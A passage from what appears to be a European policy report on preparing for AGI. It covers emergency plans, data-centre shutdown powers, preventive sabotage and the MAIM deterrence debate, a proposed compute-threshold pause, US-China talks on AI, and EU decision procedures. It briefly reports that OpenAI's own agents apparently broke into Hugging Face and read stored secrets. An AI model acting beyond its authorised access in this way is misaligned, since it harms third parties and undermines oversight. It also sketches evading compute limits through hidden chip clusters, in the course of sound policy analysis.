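The annex should list contacts who can be reached at any hour at the AI Office, the national cyber and health authorities, the large AI developers, cloud companies and data centres. Covering one desk around the clock takes about five full-time staff. An unannounced test call every three months would show which numbers still work.

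National law should state who can order a data centre operator to suspend a customer, disconnect a building or cut its power, and how much evidence each step requires. Orders could expire after 48 hours unless a judge extends them. Operators should keep a current list of the hospitals, emergency services and utilities that use each site, so that officials know who else a shutdown would affect. Compensation rules would make operators less likely to delay while their lawyers assess the cost.

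**Backup communications.** The agents at OpenAI read stored secrets, so an intruding AI system might also be able to read responders' email or chat. Responders need radios or satellite phones that do not depend on the affected networks, printed contact lists, and code words to confirm who is speaking, since AI can imitate voices.

**Stockpiles.** Essential services need offline copies of their data and software, spare network equipment and fuel for generators. Governments also need reserves of food and medical supplies. A sensible first target would be to keep hospitals, water and emergency calls running for 72 hours without outside computing. The target would then be extended where tests show that 72 hours is too short.

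Plans should include yearly exercises, which could rotate through the three kinds of emergency. At least part of each exercise should involve real equipment, for example disconnecting a test data centre and restoring a hospital's records from its offline copy. Organisers should record how long each step took and publish the results, except for details that would help an attacker. The following year's exercise should begin with whatever failed.

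## Keeping international relations stable

Governments could also cause an AI emergency on purpose. If leaders believe that a rival is about to build AGI and gain a permanent lead, they may sabotage its data centres first. They could do this years before AGI exists, because they would be acting on expectations. Europe hosts data centres that might become targets, but it has little influence over the race that would provoke such attacks.

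### Why states might fight over technology that does not exist yet

Suppose two states each hold 50 points of influence, and both expect AGI to shift the balance to 90–10 in favour of State A. If State B attacks A's AI projects now, it preserves the equal split but loses 15 points in the conflict, which leaves it with 35. If it waits, it ends up with 10. A could promise to leave B 40 points permanently, and both would be better off than after a conflict. But once A has AGI, nothing forces it to keep the promise, so B has no reason to believe it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described this "commitment problem" as one reason rational states go to war.

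Real governments don't know whether a rival will succeed or whether an attack would stop it. On average, an attack then pays only if

- Chance of the rival's lead × chance that the attack prevents it × size of the loss > cost of the attack

In the example, B loses 40 points if A gets AGI first. If B sees a 50 per cent chance of that, and an attack would work half the time, attacking prevents an average loss of 10 points but causes a loss of 15, so B waits. If a new forecast raises the chance to 80 per cent, attacking prevents an average loss of 16 points and B attacks, although A has done nothing new. A cyberattack that causes B a loss of only 2 points would be worthwhile in both cases, which is why sabotage is more likely than open war.

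How a government responds to a rival's AGI programme depends heavily on how large an advantage it expects AGI to bring. In six exercises for RAND's *Infinite Potential* series (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US president in a scenario where China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Nobody played the Chinese leadership, whose reasoning matters just as much.

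Good intelligence about a rival reassures a government that has overestimated it, but can also confirm that the rival is ahead and show where to strike. A credible agreement to limit both sides lowers the chance that either gains a decisive lead, as long as each can check that the other is complying.

History gives some reason to expect restraint. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union in that time. In the 1960s it considered striking China's nuclear sites but did not. Preventive attacks can also backfire. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded a secret weapons programme. But the Stuxnet computer virus wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, and a government considering sabotage of an AI project would probably look to that precedent.

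### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The threat of sabotage could keep the peace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If every great power knows that its rivals would disable any project aimed at AI dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

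A state can escalate against a rival's AI project in steps. It first spies on the project to find out how far it has got, then uses insiders or hackers to covertly spoil training runs or damage chips. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply come next, and physical attacks on data centres are among the most severe steps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other what would provoke each step, and to build large data centres far from cities. They think the great powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

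Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected the same month. They reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which states threatened certain retaliation to discourage others from using weapons they already had. Under MAIM, states would threaten to attack over research, at a stage that is hard to define or observe. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project, since developers can spread their work over many sites and protect those sites better. They add that an attack on a nuclear power's territory could escalate into the war that the doctrine is supposed to prevent.

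Supporters of MAIM reply that Cold War deterrence also worked without precise red lines, and that a project with thousands of employees and gigawatts of power is hard to hide. They add that sabotage does not have to be perfect, because a state that expects repeated delays may prefer to negotiate. These replies are fairly convincing on visibility but weak on escalation. A government that has lost six months to sabotage may hide its next project better or strike back instead of negotiating.

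False alarms are another danger. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing could have spent those nine days believing that the US government had begun to carry out a MAIM threat. MAIM is therefore more useful as a warning about how states may behave than as a policy for Europe to endorse.

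### Data centres on European soil

If states acted on MAIM, an American company's training centre in Europe could become a target in a contest between the United States and China. The host country might not know that the company was training a frontier model there. From outside, a site that trains models looks much like one that runs finished models for banks and hospitals, since both draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. A saboteur could attack the wrong one or cut power to both.

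The largest sites would be most at risk. A publicly funded gigafactory of about 150 megawatts would probably worry a great power less than an American site several times that size. A successful "CERN for AI" would be a more tempting target, especially if it kept its models secret.

Host governments can reduce the danger without taking a position on MAIM. They can require operators to tell them confidentially about very large training runs, and they can keep the computers that essential services depend on at other sites with separate power connections. They should also agree in NATO how they would respond to sabotage of a foreign-owned data centre. Allies have said that a serious cyberattack could trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause, but a few ruined training runs might be far too minor to do so.

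### Orders that Europe could support

Deterrence by sabotage assumes that the race continues. Europe could instead support one of several international arrangements that would shape or stop the race.

**Market-led development** leaves the pace and most safety decisions to companies. President Trump comes closest to this position. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". This approach works only if companies will delay a dangerous product even when a competitor won't, perhaps because courts would make them pay for the damage. It fails if the damage is more than any company could pay for. It may also be unstable, since the US government itself overrode the market in June.

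**A lasting US lead** appeals to those who would rather see AGI in a democracy than in China. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for it, and Dario Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to the Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering. The strategy needs effective chip controls, laboratories that spies cannot penetrate, and allies who trust Washington to share. It could fail by giving China the motive for preventive sabotage described above.

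**One international project** would have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). The United States and China would have to stop their own companies from competing with it, and the members would need to agree on who controls the resulting system. If one faction took over the project or a thief copied its model, there would be no comparable AI elsewhere to act as a check. A CERN for AI without the United States and China would be another competitor rather than a project of this kind.

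**Several projects under a common regulator** would keep some competition. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, favours a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. The regulator would need skilled inspectors, access to unreleased models and member states willing to punish violations. Its main weakness would be projects it didn't know about. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere.

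**A pause beyond set thresholds** would stop development at an agreed level until researchers could show that going further was safe. Its supporters include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose draft treaty shows how much a pause would require.

| Order | Effect on the fear of falling behind | Europe's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Market-led development | Leaves it in place | A large customer |
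| Lasting US lead | Reassures some allies, alarms China | Protected for as long as Washington wishes |
| One international project | Removes it, if every leading power joins | A partner, if it contributes enough |
| Several projects, common regulator | Reduces it, if inspections work | Helps to write the rules, can keep its own developers |
| Pause beyond thresholds | Suspends it for as long as states comply | Bound by the same limits, but its lag matters less |

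### What a pause would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, and try to prevent AGI that could automate AI research. People could keep using today's models.

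The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much training as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be catastrophic.

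Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the chips. Intelligence services and police would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, while other officials would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

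Rough arithmetic helps explain that number. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. A European gigafactory with 100,000 such chips would reach the upper threshold in less than three hours, so it would need inspectors on site permanently.

The same arithmetic shows that a state could exploit a loophole by hiding 100 groups of 16 chips in separate buildings for about $50 million. Even if linking them over the internet cut their speed by nine-tenths, the state could exceed the upper threshold in about ten weeks. Inspectors therefore have to find small collections of chips as well as large data centres.

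Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a model trained at the upper threshold in three years would match one that takes about 23 times as much compute today. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the draft, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, whereas chips are large, expensive and traceable.

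Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction intolerable. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest introducing it in stages.

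Europe would be in a difficult position under this scheme. A council of the United States and China would run it, although states with special leverage over AI development could join, which might help the Netherlands. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a deal between the two powers would last only until the next developers caught up, probably within a couple of years. Those developers could include European companies, so the coalition would have reason to put pressure on Europe. It could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project. The agreement would therefore still depend partly on the threat of sabotage, but with common rules for when to use it.

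### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have begun to talk, but about much more limited measures. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text has almost the same content but uses the term "AI" instead of Trump's preferred "super intelligence", as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify a start date, the kinds of incident that would justify using the channel or the information each side would share.

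A working channel would need all of these. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that the US and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would have met Triolo's threshold if the servers had been in China, but probably not Chan's. A lower threshold is better for preventing false accusations, because suspicion can start long before anyone is hurt.

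Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models, human control and alerts about serious incidents. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still undecided on 19 November, the day of the APEC summit. The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed not to launch any "major military operation" without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This promise seems broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But neither side can check whether the other keeps it, and a human who approves a machine's list of targets in seconds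 might satisfy it.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China will not agree to slow down while it is catching up in AI models and adding power plants faster than the United States. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

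Europe does not take part in this dialogue. If an escaped AI agent caused damage in both Europe and China, European officials might have to rely on the US government to tell them what the Chinese government knew.

### Europe's own initiatives

European leaders have sponsored two declarations. On 21 September Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 20 other leaders, including von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. It calls for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a study of an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The declaration is not binding and does not define those thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*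 (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

France led the second initiative, the Paris Call, which President Macron presented at a remote meeting on 9 November. Under it, AI developers promise to disclose known risks, build in ways to shut models down, and test for misuse and loss of control. Test results that are not sensitive would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies took part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. But the French announcement includes no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks enforcement power.

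The two texts complement each other, since one involves the companies and the other calls for an institution to supervise them. Britain, which did not join the Finnish-Norwegian launch, took part in Macron's meeting and wants to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. That gives European governments a deadline for a common proposal. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in late September that the EU would continue to seek an international safety agreement despite American opposition.

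Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch thinks this effort is misplaced. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years, while governments could already hold AI companies liable under existing laws. He is right that enforcing existing laws should come first, but enforcement in Europe cannot reassure Beijing about an American project, so it does little to reduce the risk of preventive conflict.

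### What Europe could contribute

**Verification technology** would be useful under almost any agreement. Inspectors have to find out what a data centre is doing without seeing the owner's secrets. One method is to seal records of the computing jobs and re-run a random sample on trusted machines. If 5 per cent of the jobs are forbidden and inspectors re-run 60, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 per cent are forbidden, the chance falls to 45 per cent. Inspectors can't use this method at sites they don't know about, so they also have to track chips.

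Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, has inspected civil nuclear material for decades, and the IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna, so Europe has relevant experience with inspections. The EU could install inspection equipment in one of its gigafactories and invite American, Chinese and other engineers to try to cheat it. This would cost little compared with the gigafactory, and it would give diplomats tested equipment to use if a crisis suddenly made an agreement possible.

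The AI Act's Code of Practice could become the basis of an international standard. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires developers of the most powerful models to examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These developers must also define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and, in many cases, let outsiders test the model.

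Most leading American developers have signed the code, so other governments could ask for the same documents without creating much new work. Canada, Japan or Singapore could accept a safety report written for the AI Office, and the EU could accept tests by their institutes in return. The public directory planned in Paris could hold the results. But Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The code also lets companies set their own risk limits, so two developers could comply while taking very different risks. A shared standard would need common limits, at least for loss of control and biological weapons.

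**Mediation** would be hard for Europe because it depends on American troops and is in conflict with China over its support for Russia. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful precedent, since the EU chaired the talks, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Europe could not save it. The EU could realistically start by hosting meetings of technical experts, perhaps together with Switzerland or Singapore, and offering the United States and China a draft list of incidents worth reporting. EU law already requires serious incidents to be reported, which Triolo sees as a precondition for the American-Chinese channel. The EU could offer to share its reports in return for warnings about incidents that might spread to Europe.

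**A coalition of middle powers** could begin work on the institution that Stubb and Støre want. Australia, Canada and Singapore signed their call, and Japan wants closer cooperation on evaluating risks. These countries could run joint tests, pool incident reports and refuse to buy models whose developers withhold test results. They could not stop a race between the United States and China, but secretive developers would lose sales. They would also have a set of agreed rules to offer if the two powers became interested.

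**A position on sharing benefits** would help win over poorer countries, which make up most of the United Nations. China's President Xi has already promised developing countries help with AI, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If Europe offers only safety rules, many governments will suspect it wants to hold them back.

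The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states that renounce nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could offer a similar bargain. Countries that accept chip tracking and inspections could receive computing time, training for their own evaluators, and models for medicine, farming and teaching in local languages. If the EU reserved 5 per cent of a gigafactory for this, partner countries would have 5,000 advanced chips. Larger transfers of money could depend on how much wealth AI produces. Agreeing on a formula now might be easier than later, because nobody yet knows who will gain most.

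Europe can start work before choosing between a common regulator and a pause, because both need inspectors, chip records and agreed tests. The two differ mainly in how much AI development they allow. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. They could use that meeting to fund a verification pilot and to ask the United States and China for access to incident warnings, well before Britain's G20 summit.

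## Dividing the work between the EU and national governments

How quickly each part of an AGI plan can start depends on who can approve it and which voting rule applies. The European Commission could pay for a verification pilot out of existing research funds, for example, while a common EU position towards Washington and Beijing would need the consent of all 27 governments.

### What makes a plan integrated

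Ministries should test their plans against the same few scenarios, even if they disagree about how likely each one is. If the finance ministry assumes that AGI will arrive after 2050 and the defence ministry prepares for 2032, the budget will suit neither case.

The government also needs a single list of trade-offs, with a decision on each. The health ministry may want hospitals to buy the best American AI, while the interior ministry may want only systems that the US government cannot switch off. Negele and colleagues point out that Europe cannot at the same time maximise innovation, remove every risk, keep complete privacy and full sovereignty, and avoid large investments.

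The plans should give each measure a single owner with the power and money to carry it out, rather than assigning it to "the Commission and the member states". A shared overview of every ministry's planned spending would show where two ministries are paying for the same data centre and where nobody is paying for a fallback. Usually only the head of government can settle disputes between ministries, so whoever runs the plan should report to that office.

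The EU's scattered AI strategies lack most of this, and Negele and colleagues expect their dependence on one another to slow them down.

### Majority and unanimity

National ministers in the Council of the EU vote mainly by unanimity, which lets any one government block a proposal, or by qualified majority. A qualified majority requires at least 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population between them. To block a proposal under this rule, opponents must include at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy therefore cannot stop a law without a fourth country, even though they have almost half of the EU's people.

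About 80 per cent of EU laws pass by qualified majority, according to Negele and colleagues. AI regulation is among them because its legal purpose is to prevent 27 sets of rules from splitting the single market. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows a qualified majority of ministers, together with the European Parliament, to pass such laws.

The same article excludes tax. Governments gave up their veto over most single-market law in the 1980s but kept it for taxation, which pays for their pensions and armies and often decides their elections. They also kept it for most foreign and defence policy, where a majority could otherwise draw a country into a conflict that its voters reject. Under the Treaty on European Union (TEU), however, a government can let the others go ahead with a foreign policy decision by abstaining, and its country then does not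 have to apply the decision.

Negele and colleagues would have the EU handle negotiating positions, chip supply and standards for shared computing, and leave military AI, domestic security and classified work to national governments. The table extends that division to the whole plan. The legal bases are the most likely ones, but the Commission's lawyers might choose others.

| Component | Who should lead | Legal basis | Who has to agree |
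|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures | National cabinets, using common scenarios from the European Council | National constitutions; Article 15 TEU | Each cabinet; consensus of EU leaders |
| Monitoring | AI Office for models on the EU market, national institutes for security risks | AI Act; national law | Commission; each government |
| Access to AI systems | EU for trade measures, a coalition of middle powers for joint contracts | Article 207 TFEU; contracts | Qualified majority; each participant |
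| Computing capacity | EU for permit rules, member states for sites, grids and subsidies | Article 114 TFEU; national planning law | Qualified majority and European Parliament; national authorities |
| Jobs and taxes | Member states | National law; Articles 113 and 115 TFEU for common tax rules | National parliaments; unanimity |
| Defence | Member states, with force targets from NATO | National constitutions; North Atlantic Treaty | Each government; consensus of 32 allies |
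| Emergencies | Member states, with the EU coordinating | National emergency law; Articles 122 and 222 TFEU | National authorities; qualified majority, or unanimity where defence is involved |
| International stability | EU for common positions, smaller coalitions for joint tests | Article 31 TEU; informal agreements | Unanimity; each participant |

### What a veto can cost

In November 2022 the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine €18 billion for the following year. The EU budget was to guarantee the loan, which required a change to the budget rules that every government had to approve. Hungary vetoed it on 6 December. The other governments began to arrange a guarantee without Hungary, and within a week Hungary dropped its veto. In the same deal, the other governments reduced the amount of Hungary's EU funds they were freezing over corruption and the rule of law from €7.5 billion to €6.3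 billion. Ukraine received the first €3 billion in mid-January.

Negele and colleagues cite this case as an example of delay, but the veto held up the loan for only about a week. The concession did more harm than the delay. In a dispute over AI, a foreign government could also offer a member state something in return for a veto. For example, Washington might offer to restore one state's access to American models if it blocked a common response, which a single state can do when unanimity is required.

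### Ways to act faster

The EU can already move much faster than it did with the AI Act.

| Procedure | Past case | Time from proposal to adoption | Role of the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | AI Act | More than three years | Full vote |
| Ordinary law, treated as urgent | Covid travel certificate, 2021 | Three months | Full vote |
| Emergency measure under Article 122 | Reduction in gas use, 2022 | 16 days | No vote |
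| Enhanced cooperation | €90 billion loan to Ukraine | About four months from the leaders' agreement | Must consent before it starts |

Article 122 TFEU gives the Council emergency powers to respond, by qualified majority, to severe economic difficulties, especially a shortage of important products. The Council has used it for energy measures, loans to support short-time work and the SAFE defence loans. A cut-off from American chips would probably qualify. It is less clear whether an online AI service counts as a "product", and the Council's lawyers should settle that before a crisis. The article does not give the EU command of national police or armed forces.

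**Enhanced cooperation** allows nine or more member states to use EU procedures among themselves when the whole EU cannot agree within a reasonable time. The Council normally authorises it by qualified majority. Only the participants vote on the resulting measures, and others can join later. According to Libnanews' *European Council*, 24 states are using it for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which the Council completed in April 2026.

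But this does not avoid every veto. In November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine up to €45 billion more, with a guarantee from the EU budget. That requires amending the current seven-year budget, and countries that stay out of the loan could still veto the amendment. The participants may also fail to agree among themselves, for example on a levy on AI services. Eleven countries received permission in 2013 to create a common tax on financial transactions but still had not done so more than ten years later.

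**Coalitions outside the EU treaties** can include Britain and Norway. The British-led Joint Expeditionary Force, a military group of ten northern European countries including Norway, can act without waiting for every member. A similar group could start sharing test results, incident warnings and spare computing capacity within weeks, since each government would sign only for itself. It could not change the AI Act or impose EU tariffs. Its EU members would still be bound by EU law, so they could not promise Britain special access to the single market.

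Delegating powers in advance is often the best solution, because lawmakers can debate the limits before a crisis. Under the 2023 Chips Act, for example, the Council can declare a chip supply crisis by qualified majority. The Commission can then demand information from companies and require certain factories to fill essential orders first. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the training compute threshold above which the strictest rules apply to a model, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. A plan could add a power to reserve data centre capacity for hospitals and utilities once an agreed trigger is met.

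Leaders could also move a policy area from unanimity to majority voting without a new treaty. This is a poor basis for a plan that has to work soon, because they would all have to agree, any national parliament could stop the change, and military matters are excluded.

### Parliamentary and judicial control

Article 122 is fast partly because it leaves out the directly elected European Parliament, which took the Council to court in 2025 over its use of the article for SAFE. Yet the Covid certificate passed in three months with a full parliamentary vote. A crisis that leaves three months for a decision hardly justifies bypassing Parliament, though one that leaves only three days might.

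A company ordered to withdraw its model can ask the EU courts to suspend the order, and a judge can do that within days. A final ruling usually takes more than a year, and the company may have lost its customers by then. Compensation for unlawful orders would protect the company and give officials a reason to check their evidence.

Requiring broader approval the longer a measure lasts could combine speed with control. An official could act alone for the 48 hours suggested for shutdown orders, but a judge would then have to confirm the order. Ministers could extend it to 30 days, and only parliament could extend it further. Expiry dates are not a complete safeguard, though. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended the state of emergency six times, and by the time it ended almost two years later, many of its powers had become part of ordinary law. Each extension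 of an AI emergency measure should therefore require new evidence and a larger majority than the last.

### How national governments coordinate today

Germany has two bodies that could share the work. The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, brings together ministers and security agencies and can invite the federal states. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the June meeting that approved the AI security institute also ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and armed forces with vital goods in a crisis. The government could use that review to add computing capacity to those goods.

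Germany's AI Task Force, under State Secretary Markus Richter, began work on 2 July. *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026) says the Chancellery decided to create it, while ZDFheute's *KI* says the National Security Council did. The difference matters little because Chancellor Merz heads both. The digital ministry leads the task force, whose first job was to list what each ministry was already doing.

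In November the Task Force proposed 18 measures across ministries. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026), the Task Force wants at least 80 per cent of large companies to use AI by 2030 and AI data centre capacity to grow by 300 per cent from its 2025 level. It also wants to work more closely with France and Canada to secure access to frontier models. This cooperation could become the core of a small coalition.

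These targets concern competitiveness and would give a minister no guidance on what to do if AI suddenly became much more capable. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, Daniel Leisegang (2026) criticises the government for using the summit where it presented the plan to talk about growth and data instead of how society should regulate AI.

The Task Force will meet at state secretary level at least once a quarter and monitor progress, according to mobiFlip's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026). That is often enough to maintain a plan but far too slow for an emergency, and state secretaries cannot overrule ministers. The Task Force could keep the list of measures, owners and costs, while the National Security Council settled disputes and took charge in a crisis. This would require good technical advice, but in late October the government still had no concrete plans for the long-term organisation,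 staffing and funding of its AI security institute, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

In France, the president chairs the Defence and National Security Council. The national security secretariat, which works for the prime minister, coordinates ministries in a crisis and helps to run INESIA, the French evaluation network, so test results can quickly reach the people who manage emergencies. The arrangement depends heavily on the president, and France elects a new one in spring 2027.

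The Dutch system relies more on agreement. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security brings ministries together, and a ministerial committee takes the main decisions in a crisis, but ministers keep their legal powers. In Britain, the prime minister chairs a National Security Council for strategy, and ministers meet in a separate crisis committee, COBR, during emergencies. The AI Security Institute is part of the technology ministry. Bitkom thinks the British government probably has several times as many people working on AI policy as the German one.

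Governments designed all these bodies for security crises. An AGI plan would also have to involve finance and labour ministries, which would be dealing with lost jobs and lost tax revenue long after the initial emergency response.

### What large and small states can do alone

The €75 million a year that Bitkom wants for a German AI security institute is about 0.01 per cent of the federal budget. The same institute would take almost 0.4 per cent of a €20 billion budget, which is roughly the size of Estonia's. Small states would do better to share an institute, or to send staff to a larger country's institute in return for access to its results.

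Much of the remaining work costs little in a country of any size. A small government can name a crisis lead, list the AI systems its hospitals depend on, pass a law on shutting down data centres and practise with fallback models. It may even move faster than a large one, because fewer authorities have to agree. In Germany, for example, the 16 federal states control most of the police and plan hospital services, so the chancellor cannot simply order a hospital to disconnect its network.

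Germany can pay for its own testing, computing reserve and model archive, and its market is large enough for AI companies to negotiate with it directly. It cannot change the AI Act, impose trade measures or switch off a server in Dublin. Some smaller states control things Germany needs, such as the Dutch export licences for ASML's machines. Bitkom advises Germany to go ahead wherever it does not directly depend on other member states. This is sensible for institutes and permits but would not work for bargaining with the US government.

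### From a met trigger to a new law

Suppose Germany has adopted the trigger based on simulated attacks on hospitals. An American company has just released a new model in Europe, and two institutes find that it takes over the test network in 60 per cent of attempts, above the agreed threshold of 50 per cent.

| Time | Decision | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First morning | Confirm the result, warn hospitals and send out repair teams | Named official at the cybersecurity agency, the BSI | Second institute |
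| First afternoon | Demand the developer's test data and ask it to limit access | Head of the AI Office | EU courts |
| First evening | Settle a dispute over whether hospitals should cut outside connections | Chancellor, in the National Security Council | Parliamentary committee |
| First week | Carry out the decision in each region | State governments | State parliaments and courts |
| First month | Restrict the model until the developer fixes the problem | European Commission, under the AI Act | EU courts |
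| First month | Release reserve funds for repairs | Finance minister, with the Bundestag's budget committee | Federal audit office |
| First month | Fund help for countries without repair teams | Council of the EU, under Article 122 | EU courts |
| Months 2 to 12 | Tighten security rules for hospitals across the EU | Council by qualified majority, with the European Parliament | EU courts |
| After a year | Extend, change or end the German measures | Bundestag | Independent review |

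In the evening meeting, the health minister might want to keep hospitals connected because doctors need laboratory results from outside, while the interior minister might want to disconnect them at once. An integrated plan would already contain a compromise, such as cutting all connections except those to laboratories and emergency services, so the chancellor would not have to devise one that night.

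The chancellor cannot tell the Commission to restrict the model, nor can the Commission send German repair teams. They could easily interfere with each other, for instance if the AI Office published its demand before hospitals had been warned. The plan should therefore specify who calls whom, and in what order. Estonia or Malta would also depend on these calls, because neither would have done its own tests of the model.

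Most of the legal powers in this example exist, but the agreed trigger, the standing repair teams and the reserve fund do not. The restriction in the first month is the most doubtful step, because the Commission has never used that power and the developer would probably argue that a simulated hospital proves little about real ones.

### What a plan would cost

Bitkom counts just over €1 billion for AI outside the military, about 0.2 per cent of Germany's €555 billion federal budget. A basic national plan would need only a fraction of that. In the estimate below, the institute's cost is Bitkom's figure, and the data centre's cost is based on the same assumptions as the military one described earlier. The other items are guesses.

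| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| AI security institute | €75 million |
| Planning unit with 40 staff | €5 million |
| Yearly exercise with real equipment | €10 million |
| Reserve data centre with 10,000 chips, spread over five years | €75–135 million |
| Electricity for the data centre | €24 million |
| Total | About €190–250 million |

That is less than 0.05 per cent of the federal budget. It would cover monitoring, coordination and a fallback for essential services, but not support for displaced workers or a European frontier model. Bitkom suggests drawing on the €300 billion available from Germany's special fund for infrastructure, though the same money is also needed for railways, bridges and hospitals.

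The EU could not pay for the target of 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, which would cost €500–900 billion in the middle case. Its entire budget for 2027 is about €199.7 billion (24 Chasa, *ЕС договори бюджет от 199,7 млрд. евро за 2027 г*), which is little more than a third of the German federal budget.

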